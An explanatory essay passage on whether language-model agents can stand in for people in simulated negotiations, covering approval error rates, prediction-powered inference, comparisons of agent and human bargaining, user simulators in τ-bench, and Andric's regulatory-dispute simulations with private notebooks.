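People may reject the agents' deal even when the outcome gap is small. Suppose the town council will reject any fund that gives households less than a third. It would ratify the human negotiators' 35% but reject the agents' 30%, although the two deals allocate 90% of the money the same way. People may also approve deals that are far apart. Both sides would sign a deal in which the factory supplies 10 megawatts or one in which it supplies 14, although the two are 20 points apart.

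Approval therefore needs its own measurement, with separate rates for wrong acceptances and wrong rejections. Suppose the town's part of the deal includes an energy-saving plan for households. The utility asks 200 randomly chosen households for a yes or no, and has an agent for each household judge the same plan:

| | Household accepts | Household rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent accepts | 116 | 42 | 158 |
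| Agent rejects | 8 | 34 | 42 |
| Total | 124 | 76 | 200 |

The agents accept 79% of the time and the households 62%, a difference of 17 points. The agents misjudge 50 of the 200 households, or 25%, which is more than the difference in totals because some of the errors cancel out. They recognise households that accept the plan much more reliably than those that reject it. The false-acceptance rate is 42 of the 76 households that reject the plan, or 55%, and the false-rejection rate is 8 of the 124 that accept it, or 6%.

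In the same table, 42 of the 158 households whose agents said yes would say no, so about 27% of the simulated approvals are wrong. This error rate matters to a planner who has only the agents' answers. It depends on how popular the plan is as well as on the agents. If almost every household liked the plan, the same agents would produce few wrong approvals because there would be few unwilling households to misjudge.

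Most simulations produce only the deals that the agents accepted, so researchers can easily miss deals that an agent wrongly turned down. To find these false rejections, researchers have to show the person the rejected offers as well.

High overall accuracy can also be misleading if the errors fall mostly on one group. Hullman and colleagues cite a test in which AI-generated labels were right 90% of the time. When researchers used those labels in a statistical model, the estimate was off by about 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. Agents that were right about 90% of households but made most of their mistakes about tenants would similarly mislead the council about how tenants and homeowners differ.

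When a deal needs several signatures, small chances of refusal add up. If five parties each approve with probability 0.9, independently of one another, all five approve with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%, so an average approval of 90% can mean that about four deals in ten fail. Real approvals are rarely independent. The joint figure could be as high as 90% if all the parties reject the same deals, or as low as 50% if each rejects different ones. A study of multi-party talks should therefore count how many agreements every necessary party would sign, because that number can't be calculated from average approval alone.

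### Running a fair comparison

All these measures compare simulated results with human ones, so people and agents should get the same briefs, limits, deadline and fallback, and the same rule for what counts as a deal. If volunteers play the owner and the mayor, the comparison shows whether agents negotiate like volunteers in those roles. The real owner, whose furnace is at risk, may behave differently from both.

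The scenario should also be new, so that a model can't repeat results from its training data. Hullman and colleagues report that a review of 53 studies comparing models with human subjects found only one that tested the models on scenarios new to them.

A comparison should include changes that make no difference to people. Hullman and colleagues describe a large replication study in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects from 156 published experiments. Depending on the model, they also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. If the planners simulate talks with and without a day's notice of the cuts and the notice seems to help, they can't trust that result until they know how often the agents respond to changes that people ignore.

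A simulation has many settings, including the model, the wording of the personas and how random the replies are. *The Threat of Analytic Flexibility in Using Large Language Models*, a paper in *Advances in Methods and Practices in Psychological Science*, compares 252 ways of setting up one simulated sample. A researcher who tries that many versions and reports the one closest to the human data will find a good match partly by luck. Researchers can prevent this by fixing the settings before looking at the human results, or by testing the chosen version on a new set of human negotiations.

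*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), a study of simulated experiments in operations management, warns that a model may match a human effect for the wrong reason, or miss it because an agent in one role gives the others bad information. It recommends checking each role separately. In the power-cut talks, researchers could have one agent play first the factory and then the town, with humans in the other roles, to see which substitution changes the result.

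The unit of analysis should be the whole negotiation. Fifty simulated talks with 24 turns each contain 1,200 messages, but each message responds to the ones before it, so the talks provide only 50 observations of how talks end. *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (2026) states in its title that copies of a model stop being independent once they interact.

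Even separate runs share a model and a set of briefs. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) shows that when someone treats reports with a common origin as independent evidence, the estimate grows more overconfident with every report added. A thousand runs can establish very precisely what one model tends to do with one set of briefs, but they add no evidence about whether the real parties would do the same.

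### Repeatable and wrong

*Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), a post on a research centre's blog, describes an experiment that separates repeatability from accuracy. Steffen Jahn, Tobias Klinke, Daniel Guhl and Maja Murr ran the same survey about plant-based meat alternatives in three weekly waves. They collected three human samples and used ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini to generate 21 synthetic ones. The data contain 11,648 observations on 123 survey variables.

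The synthetic respondents were created in three ways. Generating a whole batch from a single prompt gave an average pass rate of only 0.59 for consistency between waves. Generating respondents one after another raised it to 0.75. A two-stage method, which creates a varied set of personas and then expands them into a larger sample, reached 0.86, almost the same as the 0.87 for the human samples.

The better methods improved accuracy much less than consistency. Average alignment with the human answers stayed below 0.50 in nearly all the synthetic conditions, including some whose results were very consistent across runs. A planner whose simulated power-cut talks produced 13 megawatts every week could reasonably expect the simulation to produce 13 again, but would not yet have reason to expect that figure from the real factory.

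Answers about demographics and broad preferences were fairly stable from wave to wave, but product perceptions and the relationships between variables were much less stable. That is discouraging for negotiation, where planners usually care about those relationships, such as how much more the owner would agree to in return for payment.

### Correcting simulated answers with a small human sample

If the agents' errors can be measured, it should be possible to correct for them. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a statistical method for doing this, which combines a large set of easily obtained predictions with a small set of cases where the truth is also known.

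Suppose the utility adds agents for another 5,000 households, and 80% of them accept the energy-saving plan. In the 200 households that it also asked directly, the agents accepted 79% of the time and the people 62%. The agents were therefore 17 points too optimistic where anyone could check, and the method subtracts this error from the large sample:

corrected approval = 80 + (62 − 79) = 63%

The utility could have just reported the 62%. The estimate is one point higher because the agents accepted slightly more often in the large group than in the checked one, which suggests that the 200 households were, by chance, a little less willing than average.

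The correction removes the bias but barely reduces the uncertainty. With the errors in the table, the human answers alone give an estimate of 62%, plus or minus 6.7 points. Adding the 5,000 simulated answers gives a corrected estimate of 63%, plus or minus 6.6. The method can subtract a steady bias, but erratic errors limit how much it can narrow the margin. If the agents had wrongly accepted for 34 households and made no other mistakes, the bias would still have been 17 points, but the margin would have shrunk to 5.3.

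Real applications have also brought modest gains. Hullman and colleagues describe a study that added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones. The result was at best as precise as one from 11,275 human decisions. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, tried the method on 83 questions from two large American surveys. For estimating averages, using language models was equivalent to adding less than 3% more respondents. Ordinary statistical models trained on earlier survey answers were equivalent to adding about 7% to 12%.

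Wei and Zhu's rule of thumb is that predictions explaining a share R² of the variation in people's answers multiply the effective sample size by about 1 ÷ (1 − R²). Explaining 10% of the variation is equivalent to adding 11% more respondents, and explaining 40% is equivalent to adding 67% more. They think language models are most useful for new questions, where no training data exists yet. In one comparison, GPT-5-mini predicted how people rated their own health about as well as a statistical model trained on 1,000 respondents.

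The method can even make an estimate less precise, because poor predictions add noise, as Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) explain in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*. A later version gives the predictions less weight when they carry little information, but choosing the weight also requires data. For outcomes that follow a bell curve, the predictions help only if their correlation with the true outcomes exceeds 1 ÷ √(n − 2), where n is the number of checked cases. This threshold is 0.1 with 102 checked cases and 0.5 with six.

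Song and colleagues also note that the method assumes the checked cases come from the same population as the rest. If mostly contented households answer the utility's letter, the correction will be too small, and the human answers alone will also be misleading. The method also requires the predictor to have the same background information about every case.

The model must also not have learned from the checked cases. Song and colleagues use the term "double-dipping" for the mistake of training the model and correcting it with the same data. This makes the model look more accurate on the checked cases than it is elsewhere, and makes the confidence interval too narrow. Adjusting prompts until the agents match the 200 households and then using those households for the correction would have the same effect.

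People outside the company that makes a commercial model can't be sure what its training data contained. *General Social Agents* (2025) suggests defining a large family of situations in advance and testing the model on a random sample from it, so that the result holds for the whole family even if some of the cases were in the training data. The paper does this with 883,320 newly constructed strategic games.

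The method assumes that each prediction can be paired with a human answer to the same question, as when a household and its agent judge the same finished plan. This no longer holds once negotiation begins, because the person and the agent respond to different statements. By turn 8, the owner is responding to what the mayor said on turn 7, while the owner's agent is responding to what the mayor's agent said, so the difference between their replies isn't a prediction error that can be subtracted.

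Researchers can restore the pairing by treating each negotiation as a single case. They could write a large set of related briefs, simulate all of them, have people negotiate a random sample, and use the human results to correct the simulated average share of negotiations that end in a deal. But each checked case takes several people an evening, so there will be few checked cases. Wei and Zhu warn that corrections become unstable when there are few independent units. If the same volunteers take part in several negotiations, there are fewer independent units than negotiations.

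A correction also applies only to the rules under which people negotiated. If the utility later offers payment for lost output, people and agents may change their behaviour by different amounts, so the planners would need a new human sample. The method corrects averages over many cases, so it can estimate how many of several thousand households would accept a plan. But the utility can't determine from a corrected average whether the owner of the only glass factory will sign.

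## Whether simulated agents bargain as people do

Several teams have given people and language models the same task and compared their behavior. The models were usually more accommodating, giving up more in a trade, conceding earlier or tolerating more mistakes. But the difference varies with the model and the task, and in one dispute a model turned hostile more often than people did.

### Similar gains from different trades

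Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, invented a trading game so that it could not have been in the models' training data. Each game has three players and two, three or four colours of chip, and each player starts with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone. Each player has a secret value for every other colour, drawn at random between 10 cents and $1. If one player values a blue chip at 20 cents and another values it at 90, both gain when the first gives it to the second for a green one.

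The three players take turns proposing a swap, such as three green chips for four red, until each has made three proposals. The other two accept or decline in private, and if both accept, the program picks one of them at random to make the trade. Players can't send messages. A player's surplus is the rise in the value of their chips over the game. The 216 human players each played two games and received their surplus from one game in cash, so they had a small financial stake.

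The researchers replayed the same starting positions with groups of all GPT-4o agents, all Gemini 1.5 Pro agents or all Bayesian agents. A Bayesian agent is a conventional program written for this game that assigns a probability to each value a chip colour might have for the other players. It then proposes the trade with the highest expected gain, which is its own profit multiplied by the chance that someone accepts. After every reply, it rules out the values that are inconsistent with that reply. For example, if a player refuses to give four red chips for three green ones, red chips must be worth at least 37.5 cents each to that player.

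The table gives each group's total surplus as a share of the theoretical maximum, which is what a planner who knew every secret value could have achieved without leaving anyone worse off.

| Players | Two colours | Three colours | Four colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 59% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 62% | 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | 42% | 37% |
| Bayesian agents | 74% | 80% | 73% |

The differences between people and GPT-4o could be due to chance, but the two groups traded differently. In the three-colour game, people's successful proposals offered about 1.04 chips for each chip requested, and GPT-4o's offered 1.77. On average, a successful proposal earned people $1.21, GPT-4o agents $0.44 and Bayesian agents $3.17. GPT-4o agents proposed some trades that would lose them money, despite instructions not to. Other agents usually accepted their offers, while people rejected each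 other's offers more often.

The totals can still match because a generous trade moves chips to someone who values them more, and that gain counts toward the group's total no matter who receives it. Both groups also missed opportunities. GPT-4o agents often gave away chips early and then didn't have enough left for a better trade later. People often passed up gains they could have taken.

People clearly tend to make near-equal swaps, but their motive is less clear. Qian and colleagues attribute the swaps to fairness norms, and some players did write afterwards that they had tried to be fair. But twice as many responses described maximising profit (112) as collaborating (56). A one-for-one swap is also easy to work out, and players reported about the same mental effort however many colours there were. Such a swap isn't necessarily fair in money either, because the chips have different values.

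### A house price at the seller's limit

The chip game has no conversation, so it leaves out much of what negotiators do. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared people and models haggling over a house with an asking price of $240,000. The buyer can pay up to $235,000 and the seller will accept no less than $225,000, so the midpoint of the zone of possible agreement is $230,000.

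Heddaya, Dworkin and colleagues (2023) report the human results in *Language of Bargaining*. They recruited volunteers, most of them students, through university laboratories and had them negotiate once over an audio call and once by typing only numbers. Buyers earned a bonus of $1 for every $1,000 the price was below $235,000, and sellers earned $1 for every $1,000 it was above $225,000, up to $10. Without a deal, neither earned a bonus. The average price was about $229,800 with either method.

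Shah and colleagues ran 100 negotiations with each of four small OpenAI models, using the same model for both sides. The median price was $230,000 for people, $228,500 for GPT-4.1-nano, $226,300 for o4-mini, and $225,000 for both GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini. When the models could exchange only numbers, their medians changed by $500 at most. The gap between people and models is therefore probably not due only to comparing human speech with typed messages.

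The paper describes GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini as drifting to $225,000 whichever role they played. But each model was negotiating with itself, so its buyer and seller prices had to be the same. At $225,000, each model got the whole $10,000 between the two limits as buyer and none of it as seller. A human seller would have earned no bonus at that price, the same as for walking away, while an agent has no bonus to lose.

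The instructions may explain part of the result. Human buyers were told to get as close as possible to $220,000, a price no seller could accept. The buyer prompts that Shah and colleagues print come from a later set of runs and give a "target price" of $225,000. If the main runs used the same target, some agents may have settled at that price because it was their target.

To compare how the two sides moved towards a price, the team fitted an S-shaped curve to each side's offers:

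y(x) = d + b tanh(ax − c)

Here y is the offer at turn x, and tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The number a sets how fast the offers change, b is half the total distance they move, c sets when the change comes, and d is the middle of the curve. The paper calls d the anchor and sometimes describes it as negotiators normally use that word, to mean an opening offer that pulls later offers towards it. The human results fit only the first meaning, because the median d was $230,500 for buyers and $229,500 for sellers, and buyers don't open above sellers. People's offers therefore centred near the midpoint on both sides, while buyers' offers in all four models centred on $225,000.

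Two other measures describe the timing of concessions. Burstiness is the fastest rate of concession, calculated as a times b after rescaling both to run from 0 to 1. The Concession-Rigidity Index is

CRI = 1 − 1.32 ÷ (|a| × T)

where T is the number of turns and 1.32 ÷ |a| is the length of the stretch in which offers change fastest. If a is 0.5 and the talks last ten turns, that stretch is 2.64 turns long and the index is about 0.74. A score near 1 means that the negotiator holds firm except for one short burst, and a score near 0 means steady concessions throughout.

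Human buyers scored 0.64 on this index, and GPT-4.1-mini's buyers scored 0.008. Human and AI sellers were much more alike. GPT-4o-mini's sellers scored 0.74 for rigidity and 0.51 for burstiness, against 0.72 and 0.51 for people. They apparently timed their concessions much as people do, but they sold at their minimum price and so gave away the whole surplus. The curves are only rough descriptions, since each has four adjustable numbers and the talks lasted only five or six rounds on average.

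The team also varied each side's alternatives and time pressure. There were no human negotiations to compare with these runs, but the price should still respond to a change in bargaining power. With details of the house in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini's median price was $225,000 whether the seller or the buyer was in the stronger position. GPT-4.1-nano's was $235,000 in both cases. For the utility, this would be a worse fault than a price that is always slightly too low, because its planners could not use such a simulation to predict how the deal would change once the regulator exempts industrial sites from blackouts.

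### A dispute with matched personalities

Agents might behave more like people if their personas were more like real people's. Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues tested this in *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* with a role-played dispute over a basketball jersey. The buyer wanted the jersey for a sick nephew and believes the seller sent the wrong one. The seller blames the buyer and resents a bad review. They argue over a refund, apologies and whether to remove reviews, and either can walk away.

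The researchers took 248 dialogues between people who had completed a questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and other negative emotions) and openness to experience. They gave agents personality profiles drawn from the same distribution, expressed as 15 adjectives with modifiers such as "very" or "a bit". They ran 500 disputes with GPT-4o mini and 250 each with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

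A language model labelled every remark in both sets of dialogues. Proposals, concessions and statements of need counted as cooperative, and threats and appeals to rules or rights counted as competitive. Escalation means answering a non-competitive remark with a competitive one. People escalated 22.7% of the time, Claude 10.9%, Gemini 16.5% and GPT-4o mini 41.7%. Because two models escalated less than people and the third nearly twice as often, a planner can't correct for the gap by assuming that every model escalates too little.

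The agents also differed from people in the order of their arguments. People spent the early part of the dispute establishing the facts, then turned to needs, proposals and concessions. Most of the agents began with proposals and conceded earlier than people did, though Claude came closest to the human pattern.

The personality prompts also didn't affect the agents the way personality affects people. More neurotic people were less likely to accept an offer, but none of the models reproduced this pattern. In all three models, more agreeable agents ended up with worse deals, while no trait significantly predicted how well people did. The link between agreeableness and worse deals may come partly from the design, because the researchers used each agent's agreeableness to set how much it valued an apology. With only 248 human dialogues, they could also have missed weak effects in people.

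Some comparisons are more favourable to the models. *Talking terms* gave agents a supply-chain negotiation that people had completed in an earlier study. It found that the agents generally bargained like people and used simple rules of thumb, but were more inclined to agree than people were. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) lists fifteen studies that compare models with people in strategic games, all of which report some difference. That count is little guide to the size of the differences, because a study with enough measures will nearly always find one.

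### Customers who are too easy to serve

The largest of these comparisons involves customer service, where the parties seldom haggle over price but still have to exchange information and deal with refusals. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, used τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles requests to an airline or an online shop and a language model normally plays the customer. They had 451 people in the United States play the customer instead, covering each of 165 tasks three times, and compared them with 31 simulators on the same tasks. The service agent was always GPT-5.2.

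These participants were playing customers. Each received written instructions with a name and a goal, such as returning an air purifier, but nobody owned the purifier or stood to lose the refund. Real customers might be angrier, or more patient because they need the money. The team used GPT-5 to screen the conversations and discarded those in which someone had played the role or answered the survey carelessly, so the remaining participants may be more diligent than ordinary customers.

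Zhou and colleagues combine their measurements into the User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100 and is the average of six scores:

USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval) ÷ 6

The four D scores cover behaviour. D1 is communication style, such as politeness and length; D2 is how much information the customer gives and how early; D3 is questions and expressions of doubt; and D4 is reactions to errors, such as frustration, accusations and changes of approach. Each is an average over several simple counts, and for each count the team compares the model's figure M with the human figure H:

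Dice = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) ÷ (M + H)

GPT-4o, for example, was polite in 49.0% of its turns, and people were polite in 15.3% of theirs. The politeness score is 100 × 2 × 15.3 ÷ (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48, where 100 would mean identical rates.

ECE, short for expected calibration error, compares how often the service agent succeeds with simulated and human customers. The team sorts the tasks into five groups by difficulty, finds the difference between the two success rates in each group, and averages the differences, giving more weight to groups with more tasks:

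ECE = Σ (share of tasks in group b) × |p_sim(b) − p_human(b)|

If the agent succeeded with 80% of simulated customers and 65% of real people in every group, ECE would be 0.15 and the score for this part of the index would be 85.

Eval compares how simulators and people rate the service in a survey afterwards. The team puts all ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, subtracts the average absolute difference from 1 and multiplies the result by 100.

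The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, averaged 76.0 across six measures, compared with a human ceiling of 92.7, which came from comparing separate groups of people. Much of the gap came from style, where DeepSeek scored 45.1 and people scored 87.4. DeepSeek scored 86.6, 74.5 and 87.6 on the other three behaviour measures, 88.1 on success rates and 74.3 on ratings. Its reactions to errors were fairly close to the human level of 93.5.

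The simulated customers were generally too cooperative. Only 1% of GPT-4o's turns had three words or fewer, compared with 29% of people's. When asked for a name and postcode, one person typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o replied in full sentences and volunteered that it didn't remember the order number. In another task, the agent was unsure which booking the customer meant. The person answered "Wrong reservation" and repeated it, while GPT-4o apologised and told the agent to add three bags to the booking in question anyway.

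Simulated customers make the agent look better than it is. It succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators, and its success rate was higher with most simulators than with people. Simulators also rated the service too highly. GPT-5.1, which was examined in detail, overestimated how human-like the agent seemed by 55% of the rating scale and its overall performance by 18%. Its leniency was limited to the quality of the experience, since it judged whether the agent had completed the task slightly more strictly than people did.

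The team tried to make the simulator more difficult by prompting GPT-5-mini, on 50 tasks, to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and get frustrated at errors. Polite turns fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on those tasks. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and frustration became rarer. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Four models that other developers had trained specially to imitate users or human conversation scored between 46.9 and 67.2, no better than the leading general-purpose models.

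The index gives all six parts equal weight, although a planner may care far more about success rates than about politeness. It detects many behaviours by matching words, so "instead" can count as a change of approach even when nothing has gone wrong. The Dice formula also magnifies small differences in rare behaviour. If people show frustration in 1.3% of turns and a simulator does in 0.7%, the score is only 70, even though the rates differ by just 0.6 percentage points. The separate results are therefore more informative than the total.

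Many of the models in these studies are now old. The chip game used GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024, and the house and jersey studies used models from 2024 and the first half of 2025. Zhou and colleagues include later models, such as GPT-5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi-K2.5, but newer ones have replaced these too. In their sample, a model's general ability did not reliably predict how well it imitated people.

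### Whether conduct matters if the results match

A defender of simulation can reply that these differences don't matter if the results are accurate, which is why Jarrett and colleagues compare payoffs instead of words. The customer-service study contains good evidence for this reply. Claude 3.7 Sonnet behaved quite unlike the human customers and had one of the lowest scores on the index, 60.3, but its calibration error was 0.081, the same as between groups of people. Someone who only wanted to know how often the customer-service agent succeeds on these tasks could have used Claude in place of people.

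The reply is weaker when a planner wants to change the rules, because agents that match people under one set of rules may not match them under another. GPT-4o's groups earned about as much as people in the chip game when each player had three proposals. If each player had only one, people's earnings might fall more than the agents', because people refuse more offers and would have fewer chances to try again. The experiment didn't test this, but policy simulations are largely meant to answer such questions.

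The match between agents and people could also fail if the other players changed. In the chip game, GPT-4o agents traded only with copies of themselves, so one agent received what another gave away. Against a Bayesian agent or a hard-nosed person, the same generosity could be a loss. People, too, may behave differently when they know they face a machine. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* cites an experiment by Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) in which people playing a number-guessing game chose significantly lower numbers against language models than against other people.

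Group totals also leave out who gets what. In the house negotiation, the two limits are $10,000 apart, so the combined gain is $10,000 whether the house sells for $225,000 or $230,000, although the seller gets $5,000 more at the higher price. A study that measured only the combined gain from each sale would find no difference between GPT-4o-mini and people. In the power-cut talks, a simulated owner who concedes too easily would still reach a deal, but could lead the utility to expect 14 megawatts from a factory whose real owner would insist on 11.

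## Whether simulated negotiations end as real ones do

In simulations of regulatory disputes, Andric found that almost every run ended without agreement, with the agents still making counter-proposals when time ran out. This is the opposite of what would be expected if agents concede earlier than people do, since they should then agree too often. Giving each agent a short private notebook turned most of these failures into agreements. A planner who forecast the outcome of a dispute from the share of runs that ended in agreement would therefore have predicted almost certain failure without the notebooks and probable success with them.

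### Three regulatory disputes

Andric modelled the disputes on negotiated rulemaking, an American procedure in which a government agency and the affected parties negotiate a regulation before the agency adopts it. In one scenario, a Capital Markets Authority wants to limit banks' trading with their own money. It negotiates five issues at once with an investment bank, a trade association, a public-interest group and a large bank that has about $5 billion of revenue to protect. A second scenario differs only in that the industry presents a united front. In the third, which resembles the power-cut talks, a Grid Reliability Authority negotiates with manufacturers, data-centre and telecom operators, electricity distributors and essential services over whose power to cut first in an emergency.

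With five agents and 15 turns, each agent moves only three times. Each time, it sees the last five turns and chooses to support, oppose, concede, counter or exit. The program that labels the ending applies these rules to the last ten moves, in this order:

- If any agent has exited, the talks have broken down.
- If at least 80% of the moves are "support" or "concede", including every move in the last full round, the result is consensus.
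- If at least 30% of the moves are "concede", and they come from two or more agents, the result is compromise.
- Otherwise the authority decides, which means the talks failed.

The program never checks the terms. If two agents describe the same deal but both keep choosing "counter", the run counts as a failure. Andric defends this by pointing out that real talks also count as failures when positions converge but nobody ratifies a deal.

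### Agreement only with a notebook

Andric tested four models, all of which now have successors, and ran each combination of model, scenario and condition 15 times. In the baseline condition, agents had nowhere to write privately. In another, Andric switched on the model's reasoning mode, which works through the problem before answering. In the notebook condition, each agent kept notes under five headings: its own concessions, the other parties' concessions, the state of the talks, its assessment of its opponents, and the open issues. It rewrote these notes before every move, with at most five sentences under each heading.

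The table shows how many runs ended in consensus or compromise, with the three scenarios combined.

| Model | Baseline | Reasoning mode | Notebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0 of 45 | 0 of 45 | 43 of 45 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 of 45 | 0 of 45 | 41 of 45 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 of 45 | not available | 32 of 45 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 45 | 0 of 45 | 25 of 45 |

Without the notebook, 314 of 315 runs failed. With it, 141 of 180 reached agreement.

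The notebook also gave agents more room to write, so Andric repeated the baseline for Gemini and DeepSeek with the higher output limit used in the notebook runs. All 90 runs failed. Agents also failed in all 60 runs with notebooks organised under other headings, such as general notes on the situation, and in all 15 runs where they could think privately and freely. Making the replies more or less random did not change the outcome.

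In another control, the program compiled a summary of which parties had softened and how many turns remained, and showed it to the agents. These talks were the most rigid of all, and every agent chose "counter" on every turn of all 15 runs. So having the information wasn't enough, and the agents had to write the record themselves. Andric also removed the mentions of concessions from the headings, in case they were nudging agents to concede, and all ten runs still ended in compromise. Most of these controls used only Gemini, so they are weaker evidence of why the notebook helped the other models. Agreement without a notebook was rare but possible, since 2 of 45 runs reached it when Andric reran DeepSeek's reasoning mode with a higher output limit.

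To check that the rules allow agreement at all, Andric ran the first banking scenario with simple programs that follow strategies from the negotiation literature and contain no language model. One type concedes on turn t of T with probability

(t ÷ T)^β

where β varies from agent to agent. If β is 1, the chance of conceding is 20% on turn 3 of 15 and 80% on turn 12. If β is 3, it is under 1% on turn 3 and 51% on turn 12. Groups of these agents reached agreement in 14 of 15 runs. Agents that gave their support once they had seen enough softening from others managed 7 of 15. Agents that never conceded always failed, and so did agents that waited for somebody else to concede first.

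### Varied talks with identical endings

All 15 of DeepSeek's runs of the electricity dispute with reasoning switched on failed, though a researcher who read the transcripts might not have suspected a problem. The agents formed partial coalitions and offered each other exemptions. In 14 runs, at least one agent moved from opposing or countering to supporting or conceding, and no two runs followed the same sequence of moves.

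Andric measures the variety of moves within a run by normalised entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ ÷ log₂ 5

Here pᵢ is the share of moves of type i. H is 0 if the agents make only one type of move and 1 if they use all five equally often. A run with ten counters, four supports and one concession scores about 0.50. DeepSeek's reasoning runs on the electricity dispute averaged 0.54, well within the range of 0.38 to 0.63 for runs with a notebook, so the model would have passed a screen for variety.

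Those 15 runs contained 41 supports but only 8 concessions, far too few to count as compromise. Andric read the final turns of every run and found in each a core demand that another party had explicitly rejected, most often the electricity distributors' demand to recover their costs. This suggests the agents had not simply agreed and mislabeled their moves. GPT-5.2's failures were much easier to spot because, with reasoning on, its agents chose "counter" on every turn of every run in all three scenarios.

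Technical errors can also make simulated negotiations appear to fail. During the first batch of GPT-5.2 runs on the electricity dispute, an outage at the provider caused every request to return an error. The software recorded each missing reply as "oppose", so every run would have counted as a failed negotiation. Andric discarded the batch and ran it again. In the reasoning runs that remained, a few replies were unusable, but counting them all as concessions would have produced agreement in at most 3 of the 15 runs for any model and scenario.

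### The plausibility screen

Andric has no human results for the same scenarios, so the study can't measure how far simulated outcomes are from human ones. It uses a weaker test instead, based on the fact that no documented form of multi-party bargaining always ends the same way. A simulation fails if nearly all its runs end the same way, whether without agreement or in compromise.

Fifteen failures in 15 runs don't prove that the true failure rate is 100%, so the test uses a lower confidence bound from a formula by the statistician Edwin Wilson:

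lower bound = [p + z²/2n − z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share of runs with a given ending, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. If every run ends alike, p is 1 and p(1 − p) is 0. The square root is then z/2n, and multiplying it by z gives z²/2n, which cancels the other z²/2n. That leaves 1 ÷ (1 + z²/n), or

lower bound = n ÷ (n + 3.84)

For 15 failures in 15 runs, the lower bound is 15 ÷ 18.84, so the true failure rate could plausibly be as low as 80%, but not much lower. Pooling all 135 reasoning runs raises the bound to 97%, but this assumes that the three models and three scenarios share one failure rate.

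The notebook runs also fail the test, but because the agents compromise too often. Gemini's agents compromised in 42 of 45 runs, which gives a lower bound of 0.82 for the compromise rate. Andric therefore presents the notebook as proof that agreement is possible in these scenarios, and does not recommend it for making simulations realistic.

For comparison, Andric cites three kinds of human bargaining. People reject about 16% of offers in the ultimatum game, and only a minority of laboratory negotiations end in impasse. In negotiated rulemaking, the closest real counterpart, about a third of proceedings reach full consensus. Because most of these proceedings fall short of full consensus, a simulation in which most runs failed would not be suspicious for that reason alone.

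The rulemaking figure is still an imperfect benchmark. Coglianese (1997) explains in *Assessing Consensus* that the law defines consensus as unanimous agreement, unless the committee unanimously chooses a looser definition. The committee includes regulated firms, trade associations, citizen groups and agency staff. If they agree, the agency usually publishes their text as its proposed rule for public comment. A committee that does not reach consensus can still report the points it agreed on, but Andric has no label for that outcome.

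Of the 180 notebook runs, the program labeled 5 as consensus and 136 as compromise, which may involve concessions from just two of the five parties. The simulated rate of agreement is therefore 3% if only consensus counts, or 78% if compromise counts too, compared with one third for humans.

Agencies also choose which rules to negotiate. Freeman and Langbein (2000), in *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit*, note that only a few agencies use the procedure, and only for a tiny minority of rules. If those agencies pick disputes that look solvable, consensus would be less likely in an average regulatory dispute.

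Andric acknowledges that passing the test would mean little. A program that tossed a coin to decide each ending would pass. The test can rule out a simulation in which negotiations always fail, but it can't show a planner whether a simulated agreement rate of 50% should have been 20% or 80%.

### Whether holding out was rational

The agents may have had good reason not to settle, because they lost nothing in the game by failing to agree. The authority decided whatever remained open, and a sensible lobbyist in that position might also hold out and hope for a favourable ruling.

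Andric offers three replies. The simple programs reached agreement under the same deadline, so the rules don't prevent it. DeepSeek's agents explored and softened, which seems odd if they had calculated that waiting was best. The same models also settled under the same deadline once they had a notebook.

These replies show that agreement was possible, but not that it was in the parties' interest. The successful programs conceded because somebody had written them to. The scenarios assign no payoffs, so nobody can tell whether an agent would have done better by settling. The agents also have a reason to stay firm. According to the prompt, the authority will decide open issues "based on positions taken", so an agent might reasonably fear that the authority would treat any concession as the agent's new position. The authority is one of the five agents and has little reason to give ground on issues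 it will decide anyway.

The notebook result is the best of the three replies because it shows that the deadline alone doesn't determine what the models do. But it can't show which behaviour is the mistake. The agents without notebooks may have overlooked good deals, or the notebook may have made agents concede when they should have waited. Making failure expensive would help distinguish these explanations, for example by having blackouts damage the factory's furnace in the power-cut talks. None of the twelve controls does this. One does make the authority's power to decide clearer, but all the reasoning runs in that control still failed.

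A human control group would be the most useful addition to the evidence, and Andric names its absence among the study's limitations. The group could be small. If groups of people reached agreement a third of the time under these rules, the chance that 15 groups would all fail is (2/3)¹⁵, or about 0.2%. Seventy-five volunteers could therefore show whether universal failure is a fault of the models or a natural response to the game. If the human groups all failed too, the agents without notebooks would be the realistic ones.

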